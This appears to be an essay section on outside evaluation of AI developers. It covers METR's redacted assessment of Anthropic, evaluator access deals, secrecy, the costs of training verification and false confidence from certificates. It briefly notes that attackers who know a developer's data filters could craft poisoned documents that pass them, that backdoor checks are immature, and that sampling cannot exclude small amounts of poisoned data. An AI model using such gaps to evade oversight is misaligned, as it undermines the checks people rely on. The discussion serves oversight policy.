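Readers can check only part of the case for this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published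 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

The assessment covered the pace of research, not whether training had followed its declared process. Data on computing power and test scores would not have revealed a reward program that received the wrong text. METR would have needed access to individual training episodes, and a reason to read them, to find this error.

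Still, METR's access let it question the company's account. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought that Anthropic might have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's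 pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company prefers private access to publication because some information could help malicious actors and some, including details of training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators with private access can examine this information and publish their conclusions. Banerjee and Aarne give a more specific reason for secrecy. An attacker who knows how a developer filters its data can write harmful documents that will pass the filters.

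Supporters of outside scrutiny reply that other industries already allow it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that EU law gives auditors of the largest online platforms access to source code and relevant data. They want evaluators of AI models to have controlled access to the models' internal workings and to the history of the training data. They acknowledge that remote access could expose a model to theft. In March 2025 they preferred visits to the developer's offices but considered them unfeasible, though METR's team was working in Anthropic's offices nineteen months later.

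Private access protects secrets, but it leaves the public relying on the evaluator, which matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read the same data differently, but they can't see it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He wants Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

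Cankaya's proposal would reveal less to the inspector, since only fingerprints and verdicts would leave the building. But the inspectors' computers would handle the developer's secrets, which could leak. Cankaya writes that there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the inspecting side, and that every additional inspection site is another place where one could happen.

The arguments for secrecy are stronger for some parts of the record than for others. Publishing a data filter could help an attacker, but a competitor would probably gain little from knowing which inputs a reward program may use, or what share of sampled episodes broke that rule. Secrecy can also make flaws harder to find. In the case of ROCA, the people best able to recognise the flaw had to work out Infineon's formula from its keys.

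### Cost

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of their measures would slow developers down, and that this discourages companies from adopting them. Some could also make the product worse. For example, if each team knows only its own part of the data filter, a disloyal employee learns less, but the filter may work less well.

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Random sampling would keep the number of checks down, but even 3,000 checks without a problem would establish only that no more than about 0.1 percent of the work was falsely reported, with 95 percent confidence. For a company that processed a billion requests, that could still be a million false reports. This limit may be low enough to rule out a large secret project, but it does little to rule out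 a small amount of poisoned data.

The best answer to the objection about cost is that a developer can start with the inexpensive parts. A fingerprint of the code, a seed and the name of a reviewer need almost no storage. Reading a few dozen random reward inputs would very probably have exposed the error that affected 8 percent of Mythos Preview's episodes. All of this costs far less than saving a copy of the weights at every step, and it would have been more useful in the cases known so far.

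### False confidence

Certificates can discourage people from looking further. An accredited laboratory certified that ScreenOS used a generator that never ran, and Infineon's flawed chips had passed one of the more demanding evaluations available. A cryptographic proof of training could be even more persuasive, but it would show only that a stated procedure took place. Access is not enough on its own either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

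Advocates of training records can reply that the alternative is usually the developer's unsupported word, which can also create false confidence. Anthropic's first figure for its training error, though honest, is an example. A record of the reward programs' inputs would have let someone check it.

The researchers who made these proposals don't expect records to be sufficient. Cankaya assumes that methods for checking training for backdoors are still immature. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring and restricting models while they are in use, because developers may never be certain that a model is sound. They call all the defences they discuss, including data audits and tests of the finished model, significantly underdeveloped.

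Inspectors can reduce the danger by stating what their published findings leave out, as METR did with its table of redacted evidence, but readers still have to act on the warning. The BSI's report on Infineon's chip excluded some cryptographic algorithms from its rating, yet governments put the chip in their citizens' identity cards.
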